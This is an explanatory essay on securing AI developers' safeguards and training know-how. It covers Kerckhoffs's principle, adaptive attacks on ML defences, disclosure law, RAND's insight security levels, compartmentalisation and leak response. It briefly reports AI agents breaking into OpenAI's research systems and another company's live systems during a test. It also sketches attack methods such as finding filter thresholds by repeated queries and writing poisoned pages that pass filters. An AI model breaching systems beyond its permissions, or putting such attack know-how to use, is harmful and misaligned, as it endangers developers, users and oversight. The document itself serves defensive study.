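In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "The enemy knows the system being used." *Kerckhoffs's principle* now usually means that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that its users can replace.

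A modern 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who has the cipher's full design and tries a billion keys a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. If a spy copies the key, the users can generate another in moments and keep using the same cipher. Designing a new cipher would take them much longer.

The principle suggests an objection to much of the concern about stolen recipes, which is that if stealing a recipe is enough to break a safeguard, the safeguard was already weak. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) argues more generally that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, not the particular attack someone has found, so hiding the system does not stop a malicious person from discovering the flaw in another way. Some of the attacks on image classifiers fit this description. An attacker who did not know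 how many layers a developer had frozen could try one layer after another.

### Whether a model has anything like a key

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) accepts that a machine-learning defence may keep a small amount of information secret, provided that the defender can easily replace the secret after a leak and that an attacker who can query the system cannot extract it. A random choice that the system makes afresh for every input meets both conditions, but a fixed random amount added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find the amount by comparing the real output with the expected one.

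Most of a developer's secrets fail at least one of these tests. Replacing a model's weights means training another model, which can cost tens of millions of dollars, and researchers have extracted the final layer of some OpenAI models through OpenAI's API. A developer cannot change a finished model's data mixture, only the next model's. A filter threshold is easy to change but may also be easy to find. A threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, and someone who could submit texts with known scores could find it in at most seven tries by halving the range each time.

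Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's study of insights, makes a similar comparison in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Cryptographers know from decades of experience that a computer can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. Nevo says we have no comparable assurance for an AI system connected to the internet.

In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) tried to give an image classifier a secret key, so that everything else about it could be public. They reported that when the attacker had little or no inside knowledge, the classifier resisted most of the best-known attacks of the time. That is weak evidence by the standards of Carlini and colleagues, who think resisting existing attacks is little proof that a defence works, because researchers developed those attacks to beat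 other defences.

The objection is therefore only partly fair to AI developers, who cannot move all their secrets into a key because nobody has shown how to build a large language model that way. But a secret that is hard to replace and easy to extract is a poor basis for a safeguard.

### Testing against attackers who know the defence

Researchers who take Kerckhoffs's principle seriously test a defence with *adaptive* attacks, designed around its details. A defence that withstands someone who knows everything about it should also withstand people who know less. Random testing is a poor substitute because an attacker would deliberately look for faults that random tests are likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion inputs.

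Many early defences for image classifiers made it hard to calculate a model's gradient, which attackers use to work out how to alter an image. The model's weaknesses remained, but standard attacks could no longer find them. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) discusses such defences in light of an old computer security rule that the design of a protection should not be secret.

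*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers all claimed they could withstand attackers with full knowledge. Seven of the defences relied on hiding the gradient. The researchers overcame six of these completely and the seventh partly. Four of the seven classified none of the altered images correctly, and the others got 5, 9 and 55 per cent right. By contrast, a model trained on altered images, without hiding the gradient, got 47 per cent right. The tests used different sets of images and sizes of alteration, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

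Researchers then began to test their defences more carefully. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got round all 13 defences they selected, using simpler attacks than the defences' developers had tried. Those developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to the new one.

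Tramèr and colleagues worked from the published papers and source code, roughly what a thief might take from the staff who build a company's safeguards. They did not set out to measure how much the code helped, and it may not have been essential against defences that hide the gradient. Athalye and colleagues note that attacks that don't use the gradient, and so need much less inside knowledge, often work better against such defences than attacks that do. Keeping those designs secret would probably not have protected them.

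The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both report that attackers still get past the safeguards of leading language models, although developers have made this much harder.

Some safeguards hold against informed attackers. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tests a defence meant to stop hostile text from making a system carry out unauthorised actions. In 30 scenarios, no attacker authorised an action, not even the one with the most complete inside information. The researchers also checked the rule by exhaustive enumeration, which matters because 30 scenarios would prove little on their own. The guarantee covers only which actions the system may take, so a model could still write something harmful.

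### What secrecy could add

Hall and colleagues accept that secrecy can help when a developer has already built the best protection it can, because attackers must then also work out the design. They object to making secrecy the main protection, because this is risky and can create false confidence.

*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) disputes Kerckhoffs's principle. Under the usual assumptions, an attacker can study the system freely and needs only one way in, while the defender has to guard every route. A defender who keeps attackers uncertain about the system might reduce this advantage. But the paper concedes that people who practise security by obscurity do so "without any discernible method".

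Secrecy could be especially useful to a developer that watches for attacks, because an attacker who has to experiment makes more queries that might be noticed. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer has a 1 per cent chance of noticing each hostile query, independently of the others. An attacker who knows the system and needs only 10 queries has about a 90 per cent chance of going unnoticed (0.99¹⁰). One who has to experiment and needs 200 queries has about a 13 per cent chance (0.99²⁰⁰). The benefit disappears if the attacker can practise on a surrogate model instead.

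A developer can also withhold feedback. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, outside attackers could not tell from the system's ordinary-looking answers whether an attempt had worked, so the researchers had to give them another AI model to judge the answers.

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) measures how much knowing about a defence helps an attacker. The attack tries to tell from a tokenizer whether particular data was used in training, and is scored on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the most revealing tokens reduced the attacker's score to 0.548, but an attacker who knew about the removal and adapted to it scored 0.694. Keeping the removal secret therefore helped, though someone with the tokenizer might have worked it out without being told, because the missing tokens left traces that the adapted attack could use.

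Testing whether secrecy protects a leading language model would require giving two equally skilled teams the same system, but only one of them the design documents. The trial would record how many hours each team needed to break the safeguards, how often the developer detected each team, and how long the developer took to repair the fault. Repair time matters because a secret that delays an attacker by a week is of little use if the repair takes three months.

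The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that experts needed 40 times as long to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse as to defeat those of a model released six months earlier. This compares two sets of safeguards, so it does not show how much secrecy contributed. Experiments on small models and on poisoning have produced mixed results on how much inside knowledge helps an attacker, and no public trial seems to have tested this on a leading model's safeguards.

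### The case for publication

The main argument for publishing a safeguard's design is that outsiders will find faults its developers missed. Hall and colleagues give the example of NIST's competitions for new cryptographic methods, which require a full public description of every candidate so that anyone can try to break it. Companies use the same approach when they pay outsiders to report flaws.

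The history of anonymisation shows what can happen without such testing. In the 2000s, organisations published supposedly anonymous records, including film-viewing histories, and researchers then identified some of the people in them. Experts had voiced doubts earlier, but organisations took the risk more seriously only after seeing working attacks. The research also contributed to *differential privacy*, a mathematical framework for reasoning about such risks, but nobody could withdraw the records that were already public.

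Publication also lets other researchers check a claim. Every team whose defence Tramèr and colleagues examined had released its source code or supplied it on request. When Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the teams, all but one acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. If the teams had kept their code private, some of these defences might still have a good reputation.

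Disclosure can also speed up repairs, as when OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after learning that outsiders could extract part of a model. This happens only if people study what a developer publishes and the developer fixes the flaws they find. Hall and colleagues favour *graded disclosure*, in which researchers tell the developer first and the public later. They also note that the terms of service of many AI products forbid or discourage the testing needed to find flaws.

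Hall and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with computer security has limits. A model's behaviour cannot be separated from its training data, which may be private. Publishing the measure that a system optimises may also make that measure easier to game, and they know of no good parallel for this problem in security. The case for publishing an exact reward signal is therefore weaker than the case for publishing a cipher. Flaws may also take longer to repair, since fixing one that comes from training can require more training.

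### What developers publish and what they may withhold

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the framework must describe risk thresholds, mitigations, outside assessments, governance and the security of model weights. That summary does not mention protecting training recipes, so a company could perhaps comply without explaining how it protects them.

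Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model. It covers, for example, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law firm ZwillGen says a *system card*, a document describing a model and its testing, can meet this requirement. A system card limited to the required contents would show which risks the developer had assessed, but it could omit filter thresholds, reward signals and the data mixture.

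Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Protecting trade secrets differs from the other grounds because hiding a technique from rivals may do nothing to prevent an attack.

Reports of serious safety incidents go to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). This arrangement resembles the early stage of graded disclosure, when the people who may need to act know about a problem but the public does not.

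Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer can also share details with a regulator or a customer without publishing them. Following the code is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its transparency chapter applies to all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to the few that make the most advanced ones, according to the European Commission. Companies that sign the code commit to keeping documentation and giving relevant information to businesses that build on their models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The code is also meant to let the EU's AI Office assess compliance.

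### Which details are worth hiding

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take "no normative stance" on which insights developers should share or secure. They say the decision depends on an insight's potential for harm, the chance that someone else will discover it, the state of competition, and views about how fast AI should develop. This restraint is sensible for insights that mainly improve a model's abilities, because people disagree about whether spreading them is good. Firmer recommendations are possible for details that matter mainly to an attacker, based on how easily outsiders could learn them and how quickly the developer could change them.

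| Detail | Could outsiders learn it without theft? | Could the developer change it after a leak? | Likely security gain from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public base model behind a product | Often, from its answers | Only by rebuilding the product | Small |
| General design of a safeguard | Partly, by testing it | Slowly | Small |
| Filter thresholds | Sometimes, with enough queries | Quickly | Moderate, if the developer changes them regularly |
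| Data sources for the next training run | Only by guessing from earlier models | Yes, before collection | Large for small or private sources |
| Flaws awaiting repair | Sometimes | By repairing them | Large, until the repair |
| Passwords and access tokens | Not normally | Within minutes | Very large |

The name of a base model can be very useful to an attacker, but relying on hiding it is a considerable risk because outsiders can identify it in several ways. Hiding a safeguard's general design also excludes people who might have found its faults. A developer could publish the design, test it against attackers who have all the details, and keep only the current settings private.

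A developer has more reason to keep its data sources secret than its flaws, because a poisoner has to know the sources before the developer collects the data. Flaws need to stay secret only until the developer has repaired them. Publishing them after that can help other developers who have made the same mistake, as several did when they copied flawed code from one model-serving program to another.

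## How developers can limit what is exposed

A developer that keeps its data sources or unrepaired flaws secret still has to let some of its staff work with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five *insight security levels*, ISL1 to ISL5, for protecting know-how that people use every day. The measures at each level are meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number, from amateurs (OC1) at ISL1 to the top-priority operations of leading states (OC5) at ISL5. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

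### Why know-how needs different protection from weights

RAND first drew up five such levels for model weights, and each insight level includes the measures from the weight level with the same number. Much of the basic protection is the same, such as requiring more than a password to log in. The differences begin at the second level, where RAND's rule for weights is to store them only on servers, so that a thief can't find them on an employee's computer.

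No company could apply the same rule to all its know-how, because researchers discuss their methods in meetings and remember what they learn. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think completely isolating know-how would be extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. They rely mainly on *compartmentalisation*, dividing information and systems so that people and programs can reach only what they need for their tasks. A company might separate its methods for processing training data from those for running finished models cheaply, so that an intruder who breaks into one compartment gets only part of its know-how.

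The levels rest on expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based them partly on the workshop ratings, then revised them after comments from participants and from people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They call the levels a rough "center of mass" of opinion and warn companies not to use them as a compliance checklist. They did not test the levels by having teams attack companies at different levels. The levels are a sensible guide to which measures to add first, but the claim that ISL3 would probably stop a crime syndicate is a forecast.

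### The five levels

The table lists some of the measures that each level adds.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | No test models on the open internet; software that watches computers and networks for intruders | Very small |
| ISL2 | Most professional opportunists | Sharing on a need-to-know basis; access according to job; central control of laptops and phones; formal exit procedures | Small |
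| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with code names; temporary administrator rights; no personal devices or USB drives; checks on new staff and on unusual behaviour | Noticeable limits on how people work |
| ISL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two-person access to the most sensitive material; networks with no internet connection | Heavy, with limits on travel, publication and remote work |
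| ISL5 | Possibly most top-priority operations by leading states | Isolated buildings; government-level vetting; staff who work in only one compartment; separate suppliers | Severe, with no remote work and perhaps living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen, who chooses training data on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mixture. With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop.

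At ISL1, Chen reads the recipe in the training team's repository. The company encrypts and logs her messages, but any employee can open any repository, so a thief needs only one employee's password. At ISL2, she asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team for her. The head sends back a summary of how the data mixture affects efficiency. A thief who takes over Chen's account gets that summary and her own team's files. Only habit and good judgement keep the head of the training team from sending the full recipe.

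ISL3 formalises the habit. The training team's compartment has a code name that reveals nothing about its work, and the compartment's owner has to authorise the summary. Monitoring software raises an alert because nobody has sent material between these two compartments before. An insider who tried to collect secrets from many compartments would set off similar alerts. At ISL4, two people have to approve Chen's request, and her copy of the summary carries a unique marker. An intruder with complete control of her team's servers would still not have the keys to the training team's files.

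At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an office whose staff cannot see technical material. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people take it to a handover point on a removable drive. To get the recipe, a spy agency would have to recruit someone in that compartment or break into its building, then start again for the next compartment.

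The example is about competition, so the theft of Chen's own files counts as a minor loss. Someone planning to poison the next training run might prefer those files, because her team decides which data to collect. A company that designs its compartments to protect what rivals want could leave such files in a less secure one.

It is unclear how many of these measures developers have adopted. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues label their ISL1 scenario "current best practice", but they think many developers have probably adopted the ISL2 measures or should want to. ISL3 resembles what defence contractors already do. ISL4 and ISL5 would need new buildings, staff vetting and probably government help, which could take years to arrange, so a company that expects to need them would have to start before the threat is obvious.

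### Who can open a fine-tuning recipe

The individual controls are easier to judge against a specific secret, such as an imaginary developer's recipe for fine-tuning a model for legal work. The recipe consists of a configuration file, a list of data sources, instructions for outside graders, and notes on failed training runs.

The developer first has to classify these items. Under ISL3, a company labels documents by both the commercial damage and the security risk that disclosure would cause. The security risk matters for the notes on failed runs, which might show an attacker where the model is weak even if they would not help a rival much. Software can then enforce the labels, for example by blocking uploads of restricted files to outside storage services.

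This prevents careless sharing and simple copying, but an employee can retype the settings into a new document that has no label. Linwei Ding did something similar when he copied Google's documents into a notes program. ISL4 adds *taint tracking*, in which the operating system labels any file made from a restricted one. Taint tracking might have caught the PDFs Ding made, but it would not catch a photograph of the screen.

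The developer should also keep the recipe in its own repository, because anyone who can read part of a GitHub repository can read all of it. Erik Avakian, the former Pennsylvania security chief, told Plumb that code from genuinely different security boundaries may not belong in the same repository. Hacktron found that a thief could get from an OpenAI employee's account to the company's shared code. With a separate repository, that route would not lead to the recipe unless the employee worked on the legal project. A separate repository does not stop the project's members from explaining the recipe on Slack.

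ISL3 also includes storing sensitive parts separately and combining them only when a job needs them. The complete recipe would then exist only while the model was training, so a thief at any other time would have to find and assemble the parts.

Developers can also make access expire. Plumb notes that GitHub lets connected applications use access tokens that last only an hour. If a thief steals one at a random moment, it has 30 minutes left on average, compared with 45 days for a token that lasts 90 days. But copying a configuration file takes seconds, so expiry mainly stops the thief from coming back for later versions. It fails to do even that if the thief controls the account that requests new tokens.

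When someone leaves the project, the developer can cancel their access, collect their devices and remind them of their confidentiality agreement, but that person will still remember which training runs failed.

### What coding assistants can retrieve

A coding assistant may be able to search more of a company's files than the person using it should see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such tools could reveal compartmentalised information to staff who have no right to it. Documents that look harmless on their own can also be sensitive in combination. According to a court filing described by The Indian Express, Abdulrahman Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

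Avakian advises security teams to start with the assistant's credential, the password or token it uses to reach other systems. They should find out which repositories the credential can read or change, and whether it also opens other services. He recommends giving each assistant its own identity, instead of letting it borrow an employee's, and only the permissions it needs. An assistant that works on the company's website, for example, would have no access to the legal recipe. An intruder who took over that assistant would not get the recipe, though taking over the legal team's assistant would still expose it.

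An internal assistant trained on the developer's own documents is a less obvious source of leaks. It might repeat part of the training recipe to anyone who asked the right question, and file permissions would not prevent this because the information would be in the model's weights. At ISL2, a company reviews any use of sensitive documents as training data and keeps the resulting model inside the same security boundary. ISL4 also bans coding assistants that send code to an outside company.

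### Restricting outbound traffic

A thief who has opened the training recipe on a company computer still has to get it out. At ISL2, a filter blocks connections to websites known to be malicious, and at ISL3, other software checks outgoing transfers for sensitive material. ISL4 cuts the most sensitive production systems off from the internet. A malicious package like the one that affected PyTorch users in 2022 could still run on those systems, but it couldn't send the data it collected over the internet.

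Limits on the amount of outgoing data protect weights much better than they protect training recipes. If a training machine can send out 1 gigabyte a day at a steady rate, 2 terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days to leave, while a 50-kilobyte configuration file would take about four seconds. The developer therefore has to control where data goes and what it contains, as well as how much leaves. Even disconnecting the machine completely does not stop an employee from describing the recipe to someone else.

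### Signed builds and data provenance

Some controls protect the training run even if someone has already read the recipe. A *signed build* is a program with a cryptographic signature from the company's build system. Training machines can refuse any version without that signature, which blocks an intruder who swaps the program after the company has built it.

However, a signature does not show that the program is safe. If a reviewer approved a harmful change, or the build system downloaded a malicious package, the company would still sign the result. Under ISL3, the company reduces the risk from malicious packages by fixing the version of each outside package and reviewing updates before anyone installs them. Under ISL4, important software also has to be *reproducible*, meaning independent people can build it from the same source code and get an identical program. If their copies differ,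 someone may have tampered with the build machine.

*Data provenance* is the record of where each piece of training data came from, when the developer collected it and how it changed afterwards. If the record includes a cryptographic hash of each file, the developer can tell whether someone altered the file after it arrived. If a supplier later reports a break-in, the developer can find and remove everything that supplier sent. But the hash check won't detect poison that was already in a document when the developer collected it, because the file has not changed since. The record also lists the developer's sources, so it needs as much protection as the training recipe.

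### Splitting work between suppliers

The grading instructions expose the legal recipe to outsiders. The developer can send each grading firm only the instructions for that firm's tasks and leave out the model's name. Among other suppliers to consider, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list cloud providers, chat services and security tools that can read a company's code.

At ISL5, the most sensitive compartments use different suppliers. Suppose a developer divides its grading work among three firms, each with a 5 per cent chance of a breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that all three leak is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one leaks rises from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³). Splitting the work therefore protects better against a rival who needs the whole recipe than against an attacker who needs a single weakness. The breaches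 may not be independent, however. The attack on LiteLLM, through which Mercor lost data, affected many companies at once.

### Decoys that reveal copying

If all these controls fail, the developer may still be able to find out who leaked the recipe. ISL4 includes *canary traps*, in which each person or team receives a slightly different version of a document. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest altering training recipes or parameter settings in this way. With ten settings that can each take one of two harmless values, the developer could make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different copies. If a copy turned up at a competitor, the developer could use its values to identify the original recipient.

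The trap works only if someone sees the stolen copy, and a thief who uses the recipe privately to build a surrogate model and prepare an attack may never show it to anyone. Two thieves who compare their copies can also find the altered settings. Honest staff might waste a training run on a false value unless the developer chooses values that make no practical difference.

A decoy also shows whose copy leaked, but an intruder might have taken it from that person's computer. Tracing a leak to an employee's copy is therefore a good reason to investigate the employee, but not enough to accuse them.

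### What developers have done

OpenAI has described more of its recent security work than most developers have, although much of that work was a response to break-ins by its own AI agents. During a test in the summer of 2026, agents broke into OpenAI's research systems and another company's live systems. They combined several weaknesses, including passwords or keys that had leaked online, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

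The company then isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened its network restrictions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that it also reduced *standing privileges*, meaning access rights that stay active when nobody needs them. OpenAI designed these changes to contain models, but most should also hinder a human intruder, who could reach fewer systems from any one account. The company also uses AI to search its own systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections, which could let someone cross from one compartment to another.

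One developer monitors for data theft by AI models and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. That might stop a long operation, but it would probably be too late to prevent the theft of a training recipe that can be sent out in seconds.

OpenAI keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, which is the clearest case of a control aimed at know-how itself. In November 2026 OpenAI also said it would test its defences with Cathedral, the firm that had recently got into Anthropic's business systems. Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a plan to contain models during research, test them before internal use and monitor them afterwards, though such containment protects training recipes only indirectly.

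These measures do not correspond exactly to any one of RAND's levels. The reduction in standing privileges, for example, resembles part of ISL3. But in July, Hacktron's researchers gained read access to OpenAI's shared code on a budget that RAND would assign to OC2, the class of attackers that ISL2 should usually stop. The break-in is only weak evidence that OpenAI was then below ISL2, because Hacktron used three specialists, more than RAND assumes for that class.

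Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, took its security levels from RAND's study of weights, so it did not draw on the newer measures for know-how. Anthropic's assurances after Cathedral's intrusion covered weights and source code but not its staff's Slack messages about models. A company's promise to protect weights is therefore weak evidence that its training recipes are secure. It is more useful to ask how many employees can open the recipes, and whether staff discuss them in channels that everyone can read.

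### Lost speed and weaker collaboration

The main objection to stronger security is that it slows research, and OpenAI's experience supports this. The company said its security changes had taken substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays, and in August many of its projects were still waiting to move to secure systems. It estimated that monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models covered, according to Help Net Security.

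Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts mostly agreed on the facts, including that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive. The experts disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the cost at a particular company.

Suppose a set of protective measures slows a developer's research by 10 per cent, or 5.2 weeks a year, and a theft would erase a 26-week lead. The measures are worth the delay if they lower the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 5.2 / 26, or 20 percentage points. Few companies could estimate that change with any confidence, but they will certainly notice the lost weeks. This rough calculation leaves out the harm to customers if someone uses the stolen recipe to attack the model.

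Competition makes the delay harder to accept, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. If all the leading companies adopt similar measures, none of them falls behind the others, which is an argument for common requirements. This does not help a company that has to decide before its competitors do.

Compartments also make it harder for people to help each other. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs. A researcher who sees only a summary may miss a connection with her own work or a mistake in the original. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that ISL5 would be especially difficult for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

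Under the proposal, each company decides which insights are worth the effort of protecting. A developer could reserve the strictest rules for a few recipes and leave the rest of its research fairly open. It could also start with the less demanding measures, since the proposal considers ISL2 worth the effort for any organisation with proprietary AI research. In the proposal's example, ISL2 already prevents Chen from learning the full recipe, and it requires two extra conversations.

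Secrecy could also discourage staff from reporting problems. An engineer who has signed several confidentiality agreements and knows that the company monitors her messages may hesitate to complain that a model is unsafe. ISL2 includes a way to report security concerns without reprisal. Staff would need to trust that protection before the company added ISL4's closer surveillance.

### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

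OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's leading AI talent, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint. Several Trump administration officials have called employing Chinese nationals a national security vulnerability and alleged that some of them share secrets with Beijing.

Some of RAND's stricter measures would affect these employees most. For certain insights, ISL5 limits access to people with security clearance from one country, such as cleared US persons, and rules out routine sharing with foreign nationals. ISL4 requires approval for international travel, and people with access to the most sensitive insights have to report relationships that someone could use to pressure them. The travel and reporting rules apply to everyone in the same position, but an employee with parents abroad would have to request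 approval or report relationships much more often than one whose family lives nearby.

The objection to screening staff is that it treats a large group as suspects because of what a few people might do. Suppose 2 of a company's 2,000 employees are stealing secrets, and a screening system correctly flags 90 per cent of thieves but also 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 100 innocent people and, on average, 1.8 thieves, so fewer than one in 50 of those flagged would be thieves. If the company gave extra weight to nationality, more of the people wrongly flagged would be foreign-born. Some of them might lose trust in the company and leave, taking their skills with them.

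Foreign governments do recruit and pressure employees, as supporters of vetting can point out, and a company with valuable secrets cannot ignore that risk. But nationality is not a good way to find the people involved. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider risk, told the *Journal* that checking someone's identity and then trusting them can miss threats that develop later. His argument supports monitoring how people use sensitive files, regardless of their nationality.

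Compartments have the advantage that the company doesn't have to guess who is disloyal. If only eight people can open the legal recipe, everyone else is excluded on the same terms, including a planted employee on another team. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still think clearance is needed against the most serious state operations, though they describe it as an imperfect defence. Requiring clearance for only a few insights would do much less damage to a developer's workforce than requiring it for all research.

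### Responding to a leak

A developer that discovers a leak should cut off the intruder's access before it changes anything else. If it chooses a new filter setting while the intruder can still read the configuration, the intruder can read the new setting too. Cancelling passwords and tokens takes minutes once the company knows which ones to cancel, so following Avakian's advice to list every coding agent and every credential it uses also helps the company respond quickly to a leak.

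The developer must next work out what the intruder read. In Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' example of an unprotected company, nobody can tell how many copies of the recipe exist. Access records help, but a skilled intruder may delete them, so ISL4 includes keeping important logs on media that nobody can overwrite. When the records are incomplete, the developer has to assume that the intruder read everything the account could open.

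Developers can replace some leaked details fairly quickly. They can reserve leaked package names on public registries, as Anthropic appears to have done, and choose new dates for collecting training data. If they have already collected data since the leak, reviewers can use provenance records to find the pages that appeared or changed in that period and examine those first. An intruder may have had access for weeks before the company noticed, so the review should go back to the earliest likely date of the break-in.

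Changing a filter's threshold may achieve little if a thief has stolen the scoring code as well as the threshold. Suppose the filter accepts pages that score at least 0.60. The thief can write poisoned pages that score 0.90. Raising the threshold to 0.70 would still let them through and would also discard some good pages. The developer would have to change how the filter calculates its scores. If only the threshold leaked, a new one might be enough.

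A base model, tokenizer or architecture is much harder to replace because the weights depend on it. A language model learns a separate list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and with a different tokenizer, many of those lists would no longer match their text. The architecture determines how many weights there are and how they are combined, so weights from one design generally will not fit another. Replacing either usually requires a lot of new training. A company that built its product on someone else's model would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing if it switched to a new base.

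In the meantime, the developer can change the parts around the model. It can assume the attacker has built a good surrogate, build a similar one itself, and test whether attacks prepared on it work against the live product. It can then add filters for the attacks that succeed and limit what the model is allowed to do in case one gets through. A company that has followed Kerckhoffs's principle will already have done much of this testing.
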